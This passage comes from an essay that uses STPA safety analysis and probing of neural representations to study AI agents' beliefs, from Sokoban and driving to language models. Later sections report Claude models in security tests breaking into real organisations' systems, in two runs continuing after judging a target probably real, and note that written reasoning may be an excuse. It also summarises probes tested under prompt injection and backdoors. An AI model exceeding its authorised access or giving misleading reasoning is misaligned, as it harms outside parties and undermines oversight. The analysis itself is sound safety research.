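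A decoded plan can reflect the agent's choices as well as its beliefs, however. "The agent will never step here" could mean that it believes the square is blocked or that it has decided to go another way. STPA would put the first in the process model and the second in the control algorithm, but the edit has the same effect in either case. The labels don't help distinguish the two, because they record what the agent did. If a probe's reading differs from the label, the probe was wrong or the agent changed its plan, and neither means that the agent was wrong about the world. An analyst could learn more by checking each decoded plan against the rules of the game, because a plan to push a box through a wall contains a false prediction whatever the agent does later.

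### What a car's recordings can label

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images into steering and braking. As with Sokoban, a recording of what happened next can label some predictions without extra work. For example, if a probe reads out where the network expects a pedestrian to be in two seconds, the recording shows where the pedestrian actually was. Unlike the agent's own route, a pedestrian's path is a fact about the controlled process, so a wrong reading can indicate that the network's belief is wrong.

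In the Tempe crash, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movement each time it reclassified her. An analyst who suspected the same fault in an end-to-end network would fit one probe for the kind of object and another for its predicted path, then look for moments when a change in the object's classification disrupted the predicted path. The kind of object is harder to label than the path, because the frames have to be marked by a person or by a second vision system, whose mistakes would enter the labels. The recorded path can also be misleading, because a pedestrian who sees a car coming may step back, and the network may have correctly predicted what she would have done otherwise. In a simulator, an engineer can rerun the scene with the car held still to see what she would have done.

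Decoding a variable reveals little about a network that received it as input. The agents that flew the XQ-58A were given the aircraft's state as numbers, so a probe for altitude would mostly confirm that altitude was an input. The variables worth decoding are those the network has to infer, such as how the aircraft will respond to the network's next command.

### Statements decoded from a language model

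A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Its process can include almost anything that words can describe, so a fixed set of labels for squares or objects would cover little of it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to decode a situation described in text. After a series of instructions about pouring and mixing, its probes decoded each beaker's contents from the model's representations of the words that had first introduced that beaker. Lu and colleagues modelled their robot probes partly on this work.

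Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, decode whole statements. Suppose a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Ordinary probes on the individual words could detect two people and two jobs, but not who has which job. A propositional probe also identifies which person the model has linked to which job, and outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The researchers fitted the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish, so they were not just matching the templates' wording.

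They then tested three situations in which a model's answers contradict the text it has read. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in the text that tells the model to answer falsely. In a backdoor attack, someone has trained the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. In gender bias, a stereotype about a job can override what the text says. In all three, the decoded statements matched the text even though the answers did not. In STPA's terms, the process model was correct, and the fault was in how the language model used it to produce an answer.

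The researchers tested the probes in a closed world, with a fixed list of properties and a fixed set of values for each. Each new kind of fact needs a new probe, so the probes still can't find beliefs that nobody has named. The labels also come from the text. If a probe correctly decodes "the valve is closed" after the model reads an operator's message, it has recovered the model's belief, but the valve may still be open. Checking that would require evidence from outside the text.

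*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on longer descriptions, in which objects move between boxes. Probes that looked for the contents of every box in the activations at the last word did poorly, and the paper concludes that the model does not keep the global state there. Its other probes read one box at a time, from the activations at the words that name it. An analyst therefore can't read an agent's whole process model from a single snapshot of its activations. The paper also warns that its accuracy measure can make a probe look better than it is. With seven boxes of three objects each, a probe that reported every object as absent from a given box would be right for 18 of the 21 objects.

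### Where chess commentary loses the board

A program can verify much of what a language model says about a chess position. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to explain a given move in each of 325 positions to an intermediate player. A language-model judge with access to chess software split each explanation into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and checked them. Four of the six models also wrote explanations with access to similar software.

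| Model | False claims without tools | False claims with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested |

The true rates may be higher. Among 29 claims that four experienced players all confidently called wrong, the judge missed 21 percent.

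The kinds of error matter more here than the totals. The open-weight models mostly made mistakes about the current board, placing pieces on the wrong squares or proposing illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided those mistakes, but when they described a sequence of future moves, the moves eventually stopped fitting the position. In STPA's terms, a model that puts a piece on the wrong square has misread correct feedback, since the whole position was in its prompt. A model that goes wrong several moves into a variation has been updating the board itself after each imagined move, with no feedback to correct it. When chess software supplied that feedback, the remaining errors were mostly tactical, such as overlooking a defence.

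Hebbar and colleagues take the misplaced pieces as a sign that the models represent the board weakly. But they checked only what the models wrote, and Feng and colleagues' results show that a model can write something false while representing the facts correctly. Researchers could test this directly by fitting board probes to one of the open-weight models and reading the decoded position at the word where the model misplaces a piece. If the decoded position showed the piece on its true square, more accurate knowledge of the board would not fix the explanation.

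### Models that took real systems for a test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a possible process-model flaw in Claude. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had reviewed its records after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had escaped a test environment. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

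Fortune (2026) reports that each model received a fictional scenario and had to find secret information on another machine. The models were told there was no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company running the tests, had noticed. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It says the models did what the test asked, in most cases while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real" (quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*).

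The models' false belief came from their instructions, because the people running the tests mistakenly believed that the machines had no connection and said so. Anyone told this by a trusted source would have good reason to assume that whatever they could reach was part of the simulation. If the models had seen nothing to suggest otherwise, this would be a class 2 scenario, with inadequate feedback and a reasonable belief, and only the test set-up would need fixing.

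But some models did see evidence that their targets were real. The most serious incident involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that in two of these runs, the model noted that its target appeared real but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. Anthropic says this was the only incident in which a model continued after concluding that it was probably in a real environment. In another incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system.

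In those two Opus runs, the model seems to have been roughly right about whether the company was real but wrong about whether the company had agreed to take part. A probe for "real or simulated" would have returned "real", and an analyst might have concluded that the model knew what it was doing and went ahead anyway. Finding the error would require a second probe, for whether a system is within the bounds of the test.

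The instructions may also have been at fault, separately from the process model. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Such a limit, like the rule missing from Mars Polar Lander's software, might have prevented the harm even with the false belief. The research model's decision to stop suggests that a model's beliefs about its environment can affect its actions, but the comparison is loose because it was a different model in a different run.

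Anthropic's account is based on transcripts of the runs. These include the models' written reasoning, which an investigator would not have for a brake controller. That reasoning is still output, though, and can differ from what drives a model's actions. For example, a model that had already decided to continue might justify this by writing that a company must be part of the exercise.

A probe could help tell these explanations apart. Engineers could build pairs of sealed test environments with the same task and instructions, only one of which contains evidence that a system belongs to an outsider. They would fit a probe to distinguish the two, check it on new environments, and then replay the incident in a sealed copy. If the probe read "part of the exercise" before the model wrote its justification, and changing the representation behind that reading made the model stop, the false belief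 would be a cause. If the probe read "outsider" throughout, the written reason would look like an excuse, and a clearer statement of what was real would not have been enough to stop the model.
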